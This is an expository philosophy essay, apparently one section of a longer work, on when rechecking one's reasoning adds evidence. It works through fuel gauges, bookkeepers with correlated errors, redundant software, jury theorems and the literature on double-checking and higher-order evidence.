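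The two aims overlap slightly. Getting sums right is a sign of being good at sums, so evidence that an answer is right is also slight evidence that the person is reliable. This is not bootstrapping, because the evidence comes from a test the person could have failed. It would be bootstrapping if they did 200 sums twice each, got the same answer both times, and claimed to have got all 200 right. They would have a record of 200 matches, but they would still need an answer book to find out how many answers were correct.

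Some rechecks cannot count against the original answer either. If a language model runs under conditions that make its output identical every time, a second run has to match the first, so it is a no-lose investigation in Titelbaum's sense. A person can create the same situation by deciding beforehand to blame any mismatch on rushing the second attempt.

### Consistency and accuracy

Roxanne could have done a more useful check by reading the gauge twice, a minute apart, while the car was parked. The amount of fuel would not have changed, so if the needle had moved a long way, something would have been wrong with the gauge.

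If the needle has not moved, what she can conclude depends on how gauges go wrong. Suppose her credence is 0.6 that the gauge is accurate, 0.3 that it is erratic, and 0.1 that it is steadily wrong. An erratic gauge shows one of five readings at random each time, while a steadily wrong one always gives the same false reading for the same amount of fuel. The table shows how her credences should change with each matching reading.

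| The gauge is | Credence before | Chance of a matching reading | After one match | After many matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.60 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Erratic | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.08 | Almost 0 |
| Steadily wrong | 0.10 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Repeated readings that agree can practically rule out an erratic gauge, so it is reasonable for Roxanne to trust the gauge more. But an accurate gauge and a steadily wrong one are equally certain to repeat their readings, so the odds between them stay at 6 to 1 however many times she looks. Her credence that the gauge is steadily wrong even rises slightly, because these two possibilities share the probability that the erratic one loses.

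Repetition tests *consistency*, which is whether a source gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question. *Accuracy* is whether the answers are true. An inconsistent source cannot be fully accurate, but a consistent one may be wrong every time.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar point that Alvin Goldman made about eyesight. If our vision were randomly unreliable, it would give us many inconsistent beliefs and we would stop trusting it, but if it were systematically unreliable, we would probably go on trusting it.

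Asking a source directly whether it is reliable has the same limitation. Barnett imagines an island where knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. A visitor meets an islander who is equally likely to be either and asks, "Are you a knight?" The islander says yes. All knights would say yes but only half of the fools would, so the visitor's credence that this is a knight should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. Now add knaves, who always answer incorrectly, and make all three types equally likely. Knaves would also say yes, so the visitor's credences should now be 0.4 for knight, 0.4 for knave and 0.2 for fool. The islander's expected reliability stays at 0.5.

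A consistency test does not have to repeat the same question. Roxanne knows that driving uses up fuel, so she can watch whether the needle falls over a long journey. To keep the example pure, Titelbaum had to rule this out, so in his version her brother may drive the car or add petrol each day before she looks, and the readings form no pattern she could learn from. But even on an ordinary journey, the needle of a gauge that always read a quarter of a tank too high would fall just as it should, and Roxanne would discover the error when the engine stopped with the needle at "¼".

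Melchior argues that if Roxanne checks one thermometer against another, any conclusion she draws from their readings about the reliability of both still counts as bootstrapping. Otherwise she could treat the fuel gauge on Monday and on Tuesday as two sources and use each to support the reliability of the other. He is right that she cannot show in this way that the two thermometers are not equally wrong. But his definition also covers comparisons that could have revealed a problem. Two thermometers can disagree, so when they agree, she has some reason to think that neither is erratic. How much more she learns depends on whether the same fault could have affected both.

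The worse source can even be the more consistent one. Suppose one pupil understands subtraction but slips at random on one problem in ten, and another never slips but follows a wrong rule. If each does a page of problems twice, the second pupil's answers will all match, while the first's will match on only about 81 per cent of the problems, or slightly more if some slips produce the same wrong answer.

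## How much does agreement between two runs raise the probability of an answer?

Most people are a mixture of these two pupils, so what a match is worth to them depends on how often they would repeat a mistake:

likelihood ratio = chance of repeating a right answer ÷ chance of repeating a wrong answer

Accuracy alone does not settle this ratio. Two people who are right equally often may repeat their mistakes at very different rates.

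### Ordinary and misleading problems

Suppose a bookkeeper works through a long list of problems. On the 95 per cent that are ordinary, each run has a 0.95 chance of giving the right answer. Otherwise she slips, and is equally likely to get any of 20 wrong values. The other 5 per cent are *misleading problems*, on which each run has a 0.95 chance of giving the same wrong answer, perhaps because she once learned a tax rule incorrectly. Otherwise she slips to one of 20 other wrong values. She can't tell which kind of problem she has, and slips in one run don't affect the next.

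A single run is right with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so her odds of being right are 0.9025 to 0.0975, or about 9.3 to 1.

If she does a problem twice, there are three ways for the answers to match.

| How the answers match | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary problem, right both times | 0.95 × 0.95² | 0.8574 |
| Ordinary problem, same slip both times | 0.95 × 0.05² ÷ 20 | 0.0001 |
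| Misleading problem, same wrong answer both times | 0.05 × (0.95² + 0.05² ÷ 20) | 0.0451 |

The probability that she is right, given a match, is 0.8574 ÷ (0.8574 + 0.0001 + 0.0451), or about 95 per cent.

The likelihood ratio gives the same result. She repeats a right answer 95 per cent of the time and a wrong one about 46 per cent of the time (0.0452 ÷ 0.0975). The ratio is therefore only about 2, which raises her odds of being right from 9.3:1 to about 19:1.

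A colleague is also right 90.25 per cent of the time, but he has *independent errors*, meaning that an error in one run makes an error in another no more likely. All problems are equally hard for him, and his wrong answers are spread evenly over 20 values. Two of his runs are both right with probability 0.9025², or 0.8145, and both wrong in the same way with probability 0.0975² ÷ 20, or 0.0005. If the two runs match, he can be about 99.9 per cent confident in the answer. His likelihood ratio is 185, roughly 90 times hers, even though they are equally accurate on a single run.

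### Why more runs stop helping

The bookkeeper's second run removes nearly all the risk from slips, since almost every remaining wrong match comes from a misleading problem. A third run adds very little. She repeats wrong answers to misleading problems as often as right answers to ordinary ones, so further matches don't help her distinguish the two, just as matching readings couldn't reveal that Roxanne's gauge was steadily wrong. Her credence can't rise above 95 per cent, the share of problems that are not misleading.

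A mismatch would have changed her credence in the first answer more than agreement did. It should have dropped from 90 per cent to about 46 per cent, because she must have slipped at least once. Her credence that the problem is misleading stays at 5 per cent whatever the second run gives, because her answers match equally often on misleading problems and on others.

Computers can run into the same kind of ceiling. Cryptographic software often uses repeated rounds of the Rabin–Miller test to check whether a very large number is prime. A number that is not prime passes each round at most a quarter of the time, so in theory 64 rounds reduce the risk of accepting one to 1 in 2¹²⁸. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, point out that a memory fault could flip one bit of the program and make it accept every number. They put the chance of this at about 2.6 in 10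 trillion after a month without a restart, assuming that at least one such bit exists. That is more than 2⁸⁰ times the theoretical risk. By the 25th round, the flipped bit accounts for over 99 per cent of the remaining risk, so the other 39 rounds achieve almost nothing, and error-correcting memory would help much more.

### How many ways there are to be wrong

Agreement is also stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. If the colleague with independent errors were answering yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers would always match. The likelihood ratio for a match would fall from 185 to about 9, and one match would raise the probability of the answer to 98.8 per cent instead of 99.9.

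Two people who each doubt their own answer can have good reason to believe it once they find that they agree, provided there are enough possible wrong answers. In an example from *Peer disagreement and models of error* (Pruss, 2018), two diners work out a 15 per cent tip on a very large bill. One gets $435.51 and gives it a credence of 0.3. The other gets the same figure with a credence of 0.2. Pruss argues that they should believe the answer rather than average their credences to 0.25, because random mistakes are unlikely to have led them both to $435.51.

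Suppose the diners' credences, 0.3 and 0.2, are the chances that their own calculations are right, and that wrong answers are spread evenly over 100 amounts. They are both right with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and both wrong by the same amount with probability 0.7 × 0.8 ÷ 100 = 0.0056. If their answers match, each can be about 91 per cent confident in the shared answer. The argument depends on Pruss's stipulation that the errors are random. If both diners might have misread the same smudged total, the match would be much weaker evidence.

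### Checking by a different method

Suppose the bookkeeper uses a different method for her second run, one that goes wrong in the same way as the first on half of the misleading problems but treats the other half like ordinary ones. The probability that both answers are right is still 0.8574. The probability that they are wrong and match drops from 0.0452 to about 0.0227, nearly all of it from problems that mislead both methods. If the two answers match, she can be about 97.4 per cent confident that they are right.

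Most of this gain comes from the small overlap between the problems that mislead the two methods, although the second method is also more accurate because fewer problems mislead it. If the second method also had trouble with another 2.5 per cent of problems that the first handles well, the two would be equally accurate, and a match would still give a probability of about 97.3 per cent.

There is still a ceiling on the probability, because repeating both methods can't expose an error they share. But with two methods she has a chance of discovering that a problem is misleading. In the original version of the example, a disagreement between them raises her credence that the problem is misleading from 5 per cent to about 23 per cent, which no result from repeating the first method could have done.

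### When programs fail together

Software engineers faced this question when they tried to make flight-control programs safer. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification without consulting one another, and the computer uses the majority output. If the programs failed independently, a few mediocre programs could together form a very reliable system.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate teams are not enough. Let θ be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on a given input. If two programs come from separately chosen programmers, both will fail on that input with probability θ × θ. Averaging over all the inputs the system will meet gives

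P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E is the average, weighted by how often each input comes up. E[θ]² is the answer that independence would give. Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much the difficulty varies from input to input. It is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that land tails 40 per cent of the time under one condition and 60 per cent under another. If someone chooses the condition at random and tosses both coins under it, each lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, not the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent. Seeing one coin land tails makes it more likely that the condition favours tails, even though neither coin affects the other.

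The formula also applies to the bookkeeper's runs, with θ as the chance that a run goes wrong on a given problem. It is 0.05 on ordinary problems and 1 on misleading ones, since she never gets those right. Then

E[θ] = 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0975

E[θ²] = 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 1² = 0.0524

Her two runs are both wrong about 5.2 per cent of the time. If they were independent, the figure would be 0.0975², or about 0.95 per cent. The difference is the variance. The 5.2 per cent is slightly higher than her 4.5 per cent chance of a wrong match because it includes cases where the two wrong answers differ.

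Failures can be rare without being independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, about 99 per cent of inputs never cause any program to fail, and the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. Five programs voting together fail roughly a hundred times less often than one, but an engineer who assumed independence would expect them to fail more than 100,000 times less often. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

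These figures came from invented distributions of difficulty because hardly any data existed, though an experiment with independently written programs soon followed. The formula itself is a consequence of how the programs are chosen. It may be optimistic for a person's rechecks, because it assumes that each run starts afresh, and someone who remembers their first answer may drift back to it.

Adding more programs can make a system worse. If 60 per cent of programmers would write a program that fails on a particular input, a single program has a 40 per cent chance of handling that input correctly, but a majority vote among many programs will almost certainly get it wrong.

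### What large juries converge on

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet argued that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) show that with 100,000 such voters, each right only 51 per cent of the time, the majority would be wrong about once in eight billion decisions.

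The weak point is the assumption that the runs are independent. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine the wind blowing an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror sees the same hair, so adding jurors adds no new evidence. Someone who knew that a defendant was guilty and heard ten jurors vote to acquit would guess that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too. If the votes were independent given the truth, the first ten would not change how they expected the eleventh juror to vote.

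In Dietrich and List's model, the defendant's guilt affects the votes only through the evidence, and each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, its majority converges on the ideal observer's verdict, which is wrong whenever the evidence is misleading.

The same limit applies to what an outsider can conclude from the vote. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and the evidence points to the correct verdict nine times in ten. A unanimous guilty vote can't raise the probability of guilt above 90 per cent, so if a court requires 95 per cent to convict, even ten million jurors would not be enough.

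Dietrich and Spiekermann extend the idea to anything that influences all the voters at once. Economists may share a mistaken theory as well as misleading data, or all have headaches because of the weather. If each economist is more likely to be right than wrong on 80 per cent of problems, and more likely to be wrong on the rest, the majority of a very large group will be right 80 per cent of the time.

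The bookkeeper can count each run as a vote. The table shows how often more than half of her runs give the right answer, and the same figure for her colleague.

| Number of runs | Bookkeeper | Colleague with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| 5 | 94.9% | 99.2% |
| No limit | 95% | 100% |

Voting helps her because it corrects most of her slips, but it can also reduce accuracy. In another of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, half of the problems are easy, and each voter gets them right 99 per cent of the time. On the other half, each voter is right 49 per cent of the time. A single voter is right on 74 per cent of all problems, but a huge group is right on only about 50 per cent, because each voter's slight tendency to err on the hard problems makes the majority almost certain to be wrong on them. Their theorem that larger groups do better excludes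 such cases because it requires, roughly, that voters are above chance by a given amount at least as often as they are below it by the same amount.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but the voters may still have read the same misleading report. Two runs by one person can also have shared causes, even if she has completely forgotten the first run.

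This problem also affects arithmetic, even though the numbers in a sum never point to a wrong total the way the hair points to the wrong person. The encyclopedia considers mathematicians voting on a conjecture, where logic alone fixes the right answer, and says even a very large group can get it wrong if the question misleads them or the relevant facts are hard to see. The wrongly learned tax rule pushes the bookkeeper's runs toward the same wrong answer, as the hair does with the jury.

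### One instrument or two?

So far, a check has been worth more the less it shares with the original. But Bovens and Hartmann found in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that two matching reports from one instrument are sometimes better evidence than matching reports from two.

Their model makes a strong assumption about unreliable instruments. An instrument is either perfect or a randomiser, whose reports have nothing to do with the facts, and the user doesn't know which. Let r be the probability that it is perfect, and a the probability that a randomiser gives a positive report. Repeating the test on the same instrument is better when

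(1 − r) × (1 − a) > ½

This can only happen if the instrument is probably unreliable and a randomiser seldom gives positive reports.

For example, suppose a landlord thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that some old paint contains lead. One test kit in five is perfect, and the rest show a positive result at random a fifth of the time. After one positive result, the landlord should be 69 per cent confident that the paint contains lead. This rises to 88 per cent if the same kit gives a second positive, but only to 84 per cent if a different kit does.

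The second result from the same kit is also evidence about the kit. Randomisers seldom give two positives, so the probability that the kit is perfect rises from 20 per cent to 76 per cent. With two kits, each has given only one positive, and the probability that a given kit is perfect is 46 per cent. If four kits in five were perfect, the landlord would have less to learn about them, and using two kits would be better than using one twice.

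The result depends heavily on how the bad kits fail. Suppose a fifth of them are stuck on positive and the rest are stuck on negative. A kit that has given one positive will then always give another, so retesting with it leaves the landlord's probability at 69 per cent, while a positive from a second kit still raises it to 84 per cent. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, shows more generally that varied sources regain their advantage if unreliable ones are systematically biased instead of random, although allowing for degrees of independence complicates this. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) objects that in both models an unreliable instrument provides no relevant information. Its own model lets reliable instruments make random errors and biased ones vary in how they are wrong, which is closer to how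 people calculate.

Bovens and Hartmann's result matters most to someone rechecking a sum when the main worry is erratic work. For example, a man with a high fever may wonder whether he can still add. If he gets the same six-digit total twice, he has good evidence that he can, and he may learn more from this than from getting the same total as an equally feverish friend.

### When everyone agrees

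Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second positive result can lower confidence in a hypothesis. This can happen when one doubtful instrument tests two predictions of the hypothesis and gives a positive result for both. If the instrument would often give positive results whether or not a prediction is true, and the predictions were unlikely to come true even if the hypothesis were correct, two positives are mainly a sign that the instrument is broken.

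Gunn and colleagues show that a long run of unanimous results can support an answer less than a short run does. They imagine a laboratory testing whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. British clay contains a trace element, and each test for it is wrong 30 per cent of the time. But some potters added the element themselves, and their pots, 1 per cent of the total, test positive 90 per cent of the time wherever they came from. After five positive results in a row, the pot is about 95 per cent likely to be British. After 20, the probability is about 62 per cent, and further positives move it towards 50. An ordinary British pot would very rarely test positive 20 times in a row, so the pot is probably contaminated, in which case the results are not evidence of its origin.

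Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to police line-ups. In experiments with staged crimes, witnesses picked out the culprit about 52 per cent of the time. The researchers estimate that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect about 13 per cent of the time. They also suppose that one line-up in a hundred is so biased that each witness picks the suspect 90 per cent of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can make the suspect 95 per cent likely to be guilty. The probability of guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and then falls, because each further agreeing witness makes a biased line-up more likely. Ten witnesses are about 240 times as likely to all pick the suspect in a biased line-up as in a fair one with a guilty suspect.

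In a post also called *Too good to be true*, a statistics blogger doubts that this describes real line-ups, since the paper contains no data from them and seems to depend heavily on its assumptions about independence. One commenter adds that even in a well-run line-up, witnesses might all pick the same person because they remember a striking feature. Both objections weaken the particular figures, but the second also gives another reason to expect shared errors. Gunn and colleagues accept that real biases would vary in strength and that the result depends on how they vary. They also say that if tests on contaminated pots still gave a little information about the pots' origin, confidence would dip and then eventually climb back towards certainty.

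Unanimity is suspicious only when we would expect good sources to disagree sometimes. Derek Abbott, one of the paper's authors, gives a counterexample in the University of Adelaide's *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016). If a suspect had held all the witnesses hostage for a month, we would expect them to agree about who the kidnapper was.

The bookkeeper's credence levelled off at 95 per cent because she repeated right answers to ordinary problems as often as wrong answers to misleading ones. If she instead repeated the wrong answer to a misleading problem 99 per cent of the time, because applying the mistaken rule gave her fewer chances to slip, her credence would be 94.6 per cent after two matching runs, 92.6 per cent after ten and 71 per cent after fifty. It would fall because she usually slips once in twenty runs, so a long series without a slip suggests that the problem is misleading.

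## What does going through one's reasoning again give that remembering the answer does not?

The bookkeeper went back to the figures for every run. Remembering her earlier answer would have been much quicker, but it seems to add nothing. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen imagines doing some calculations in his head, becoming fairly confident that the answer is 43, and then reflecting that he just got 43. He thinks this should not change his confidence. He should become more confident if he learns that a reliable friend also got 43, and less confident if the friend got 45.

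This is a little puzzling, because the friend may be no better at arithmetic than Christensen. To a stranger, Christensen's getting 43 would be just as good evidence as his friend's getting it. Christensen explains the difference by saying that he wants to find out whether he has misread the evidence. He can check his reaction to the evidence against another person's, but not against itself. He therefore calls facts about his own conclusions "relatively inert" for him.

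Some evidence also matters more to one person than to everyone else, as the altitude mattered to the pilot but not to someone on the ground. Christensen's example is a drug trial in which he may have taken a pill that makes people bad at algebra without their noticing.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A diner who adds up the prices on a bill and gets 43 has already used the prices as evidence for the total. If she then treats "I got 43" as a further reason to believe the total, she seems to count the same evidence twice.

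In *Is evidence about one's own doxastic states inert?*, Lasonen-Aarnio gives two examples of this mistake. Someone reads −15°C on a thermometer, looks again a moment later and becomes more confident, even though they were certain the reading would not change. Someone else hears from Laura that it is −15°C and becomes more confident when Dave says so too, even though they know Dave repeats whatever Laura says about the weather. Dave would be no more help if he repeated Laura 80 per cent of the time and tossed a coin otherwise, because he would still have no information of his own about the temperature.

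A remembered answer is like Dave's report. Someone who got 43 will remember getting 43 whether or not it was right, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Memory can still stand in for reasoning a person has forgotten. If the diner finds "43" in her own handwriting on an old bill and has forgotten how she got it, she can trust it as much as she trusts her past arithmetic. But the note gives her no reason to be more confident than she was when she wrote it.

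Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, looks at two ways to avoid double counting. Both use *screening off*, which he illustrates with the example of a detective investigating a suspect. The suspect's fingerprints at the crime scene are evidence of guilt because they are evidence that the suspect was there. Once the detective knows that the suspect was there, the fingerprints add no further evidence of guilt, so the suspect's presence screens them off.

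The evidence might screen off the judgement, in which case the fact that the diner got 43 from the prices is irrelevant, since she has the prices themselves. Or the judgement might screen off the evidence. Then, once she has reached 43, she should set the prices aside and reason only from the fact that someone as reliable as she is got 43.

Weatherson argues that the second view is false, although he thinks several philosophers, including Christensen and Elga, need it. His main objection is a regress. If the diner's judgement replaces the prices, she will presumably form a new judgement based on the old one. The new judgement should then replace the old one, and so on, until she has no evidence left.

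Weatherson also describes Helen, a doctor 12 hours into a shift, when doctors tend to be too cautious. She thinks a patient probably needs a certain drug, but it might do harm, so she wants to run more tests. If her judgement replaced the medical evidence, she ought to correct it for tired doctors' excessive caution and prescribe the drug without the tests. He calls skipping them a horrible breach of good practice. The example is weaker than the regress, because a defender could say the correction should make Helen only slightly more confident, not enough to skip the tests.

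Weatherson's own view is that someone who knows that a basket contains two apples, two oranges and no other fruit should believe that it contains four pieces of fruit, even if they have made mistakes with simple sums before. This is plausible for two plus two, but less helpful with a long bill, where the diner can't see at a glance whether she has followed the evidence correctly.

Weatherson still sees a reason to recheck. He thinks the sleepless doctor should keep believing what the medical evidence supports, but that before she prescribes anything, her duty of care may require her to know that she knows it.

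### Treating oneself as a thermometer

In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), Roger White says that he treats another person as a thermometer when he uses their beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. He asks whether he should treat himself the same way. If so, it seems that he can't reasonably trust his own convictions over someone else's unless he already had reason to think he was more likely to be right. He uses probabilistic arguments to suggest that this predicament may not be as bad as it seems.

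Roush, in *Second Guessing*, gives a rule for reading the thermometer:

new credence in a claim = probability that the claim is true, given that one believes it to degree *n*

Roush gives the example of an eyewitness who is 95 per cent confident that John is the murderer and then learns that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. If witnesses who are 95 per cent confident are right 70 per cent of the time, the witness should lower her credence to 0.7. If they were underconfident, she should raise it. Roush applies the same rule to other people's beliefs and calls it the "Reverse Golden Rule", because people who follow it treat themselves as they would treat others.

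Roush's rule explains Christensen's example without giving facts about oneself any special status. If he is 90 per cent confident in 43, and is right nine times in ten when he is that confident, then reflecting that he got 43 does not change how confident he should be. He would have to revise his confidence only if he learned something new about his reliability. Roush also warns that using evidence to form a credence and then using it again to defend that credence is double counting.

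Correcting one's confidence might seem to lead to a regress like the one Weatherson describes. In his example, someone knows that he is slightly overconfident about baseball, so that when his credence in a win is 0.75, it should be 0.73. If he treated 0.73 as a new opinion and corrected it by the same formula, he would get 0.71. He could repeat this until his credence was close to 0.5, as if he knew nothing about either team.

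Roush answers that the corrected opinion needs its own track record. The baseball fan should ask how often teams win when he starts at 0.75 and corrects to 0.73. He can stop correcting if they win 73 per cent of the time. Without a record of such cases, he has no evidence to justify another correction. Roush thinks that people usually run out of evidence about themselves very early, perhaps after one correction, and that chronic self-doubters go wrong by not noticing this. However, how well the rule works depends on how accurate a person's beliefs about their own reliability are, and a diner who has never had her sums checked may have little evidence about hers.

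### Finding out what one thinks

Lasonen-Aarnio argues that evidence about one's own opinions can affect what one should believe. Her examples involve people who are not sure what they think. In one, an election forecaster, Chandra, learns from a trustworthy source that he tends to underestimate candidates running for a second term. When he then discovers that his own credence in Obama's re-election is 0.8, it seems that he should raise it.

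She argues that opinions can be informative even without a known bias like Chandra's. Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that her evidence supports a claim or counts against it, and believes her opinions follow the evidence 80 per cent of the time. If she discovers she is confident of the claim, her credence that the evidence supports it should rise from 0.5 to 0.8.

Lasonen-Aarnio uses the same idea to answer the charge of double counting. If Laura is shouting into the wind and barely audible, Dave's repetition can help a listener work out what she said. A typed transcript can help a reader who has the original but struggles with the handwriting. Likewise, if it is unclear what a body of evidence supports, a fairly reliable opinion about it can be informative. She adds that if opinions were worthless to anyone who already had the evidence, a friend's opinion would be worthless too.

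These arguments don't refute Christensen's example. He already knew that he had got 43 when he decided how confident to be, so he had nothing left to learn about his opinion. But the arguments suggest that his reflection was useless because he had already taken that fact into account, not because the fact was about himself.

### Why a second run is different

Adding up the same prices again gives you no new information about the prices, but a matching total is evidence that you added them correctly the first time, just as a friend's matching total would be. In the same way, Dave could check a reported temperature by going outside and reading the thermometer himself.

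Lasonen-Aarnio notes that even people who think their present opinions don't count as evidence may accept that their past opinions can, just as another person's can, if their past and present opinions are independent enough. She imagines someone who carefully assessed a body of evidence, lost all memory of doing so and then assessed it again. The diner doesn't have to forget her first answer, but she does have to reach the second without relying on it.

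Suppose she gets nine in ten such bills right, her mistakes are random slips, and there are 20 equally likely wrong totals. Suppose also that on her second attempt she may recall the old total and write it down, thinking she has worked it out. The table shows how confident she should be if the two totals match.

| Chance that she only recalled the first total | Credence after a match |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% |
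| 10% | 98.7% |
| 50% | 94.4% |
| 100% | 90% |

If she definitely recalled the total, the match gives her no new evidence, and her confidence stays at 90 per cent. Even a 10 per cent chance that she recalled it leaves the risk of error about 20 times as high as after a genuine second run. The double-counting objection therefore applies to a rerun only to the extent that the second answer had to match the first.

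### Checking what one already knows

After a few good checks, the diner presumably knows the total. Some philosophers think she should then stop. Friedman (2019), in *Checking Again*, describes someone who turns off the stove and keeps going back to make sure. They look at the dial twice, feel the burner, ask a neighbour to look and then ask a friend. This is plainly a waste of time, but Friedman asks whether it is also a mistake about evidence, since each new test seems to provide more evidence.

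Her argument starts from the idea that genuine checking is a kind of inquiry, and that people inquiring into a question suspend judgement about it. It would be odd to say you know who won the 2016 presidential election and then wonder who won it. Palmira's *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* summarises the rest of the argument as a dilemma. If each check leaves the worrier with less evidence, they eventually can't rationally conclude that the stove is off. If each check gives them more, the evidence will eventually be too strong for them to rationally reopen the question.

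Friedman accepts some rechecking. She would want surgeons to look at the chart before amputating an arm, even if they know which arm it is, though she suspects that repeating exactly the same test soon achieves nothing. But Woodard's *Why Double-Check?* quotes her earlier claim that people who know the answer to a question ought not to be investigating it.

Woodard thinks people can know something while they check it. She compares two students in a maths exam who both know the answers to many of the questions. Alysha prepared well, so she has time to check her work, but Brad does not. If checking meant giving up knowledge, Alysha would know less than Brad while she checked, just because she was more diligent.

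According to Woodard, people who already know something can still gain from checking it. They may become certain, or come to know that they know. They may also make the belief more resilient, so new evidence is less likely to make them abandon it. For example, Sam remembers that on Monday he packed a bottle of sriracha for a trip on Saturday. On Thursday he looks in his bag so that he won't feel the need to check later.

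A check can also protect a belief against more kinds of error. Biologists used light microscopes to establish that blood platelets contain dense bodies. In Woodard's example, a researcher who knows this repeats the work with an electron microscope, which relies on different physical processes. If something about light microscopy had produced a false image, the electron microscope would probably not reproduce it.

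Looking again through the same light microscope would not correct a false image of that kind. It might still make the researcher more certain of the result, but that certainty is only worth having if the check justifies it.

Haziza, in *Inquiring and Making Sure*, agrees that it can be rational to check what one knows, but thinks that inquiry still aims at knowledge. People can rationally pursue a goal they have already reached if they aren't sure they have reached it, as when someone presses the lock button on a car key though the car is already locked. Similarly, a surgeon who knows that she has to remove the left kidney may reread the file to make sure that she knows.

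This fits ordinary speech better than Friedman's view does. It sounds absurd to wonder who won an election when one already knows the winner, but it isn't strange to say, "I know I locked it, but I'll just make sure." The disagreement between Woodard and Haziza matters less in the diner's case, since both would let her go over the bill again.

Haziza also gives an example in which simple repetition helps. Each press of a car key's button has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of locking the car, and the driver has no other sign of whether it is locked. It may be rational to press three times, because the chance that all three presses fail is one in a billion. But pressing again doesn't help if the key's battery is flat.

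### What makes something a check?

Melchior holds that a method checks a claim only if it would show the claim to be false if the claim were false. The key with the flat battery fails this test if the driver listens only for the button's click, because the button would click even if the car were unlocked. Remembering an answer also fails, because the diner would remember 43 whatever the correct total was.

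The condition needs some care with arithmetic, because the prices have only one possible total. But the diner might have got a different figure, so it is useful to ask whether the method would have exposed a mistake if she had made one.

Whether going through the reasoning again helps depends on the mistake. It would probably have exposed a slip in the arithmetic, but not a mistaken belief that the tip was 15 per cent when the group had agreed on 20.

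Some checks that look better than they are also fail Melchior's condition. The diner with the wrong tip in mind, unlike someone running a no-lose investigation, may honestly but wrongly expect a second run to reveal any mistake.

### When the only check has the same fault

Palmira thinks that people have a duty to double-check their reasoning whenever they receive strong enough higher-order evidence that it may be unreliable. Suppose Andrea correctly works out in her head that she owes $45 for dinner. Someone trustworthy then tells her that she has taken a pill that probably makes her arithmetic unreliable without her noticing. On Palmira's view, Andrea ought to double-check, even though the pill has in fact had no effect.

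Andrea can double-check the total directly, by using a calculator or asking the manager, or indirectly, by getting tested for the pill's effects or finding out whether her informant is reliable about such things. Palmira argues that she has a duty to double-check because doing so is a reliable way to reach the truth in situations like hers. If the pill had worked and the real total were $43, the calculator would have shown it.

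Palmira adds that people may treat a belief as settled if they may keep it, but should not if they ought to double-check it. Andrea therefore may not simply go on believing that she owes $45, even though she is right. This is hard to reconcile with Woodard's suggestion that people may sometimes be required to check what they know. Palmira can allow such requirements if they are practical. For example, a secret service with a well-founded belief that an attack is coming should still investigate further because so much is at stake.

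Suppose Andrea has no calculator and nobody to ask, so she can only redo the sum in her head. Palmira admits that checking would be pointless if every available method were unreliable, but sets that case aside as a problem about global scepticism. Andrea's situation is much more ordinary. The pilot who may be short of oxygen has only her own brain to check her fuel calculation, and a pupil doing homework alone may know only one method of subtraction.

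Whether repeating the sum helps Andrea depends on what the pill does. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that it has worked and she gets all such sums wrong, and that otherwise she gets them right. After she first gets $45, her credence in that answer should be 0.2. If the pill works by making her pick one of 20 wrong totals at random each time, getting $45 again should raise her credence to 0.83. If it works by making her repeat the same mistake, her credence should stay at 0.2. If she thinks the two kinds of pill are equally likely, one match should raise her credence to 0.32, and further matches can never raise it above a third.

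This causes trouble for Palmira's answer to another objection. Suppose 50 trustworthy people tell Andrea about the pill, one after another, and she double-checks each time. Palmira says if Andrea keeps getting $45, she gains evidence that she is reliable about bills, which will eventually outweigh the warnings. That is reasonable if Andrea uses a calculator. But if she does every check in her head, she is in much the same position as Roxanne with her fuel gauge, and 50 matches may only show that the pill affects her consistently.

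Palmira also denies that people escape the duty just because they lack the time or ability to carry it out. Andrea could then have a duty she can't fulfil and a belief she isn't allowed to keep. She can at least follow Roush's rule without redoing the sum, by lowering her confidence to match how often people who have taken the pill get such sums right.

She might do better to try a different calculation. Suppose she remembers that last week a calculator gave $36 as her share of a $60 bill split between two people, with a 20 per cent tip. If she works this out again now and gets $36, she has some evidence that the pill hasn't affected her, provided she does the calculation and doesn't just remember the answer.

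## When does careful checking justify holding firm against a friend's different answer?

Andrea had nobody to ask, but most people who work out a restaurant bill are with someone who has worked it out too, and sometimes their answers differ. Each person must then decide how far to trust their own answer, and whether having checked it makes a difference.

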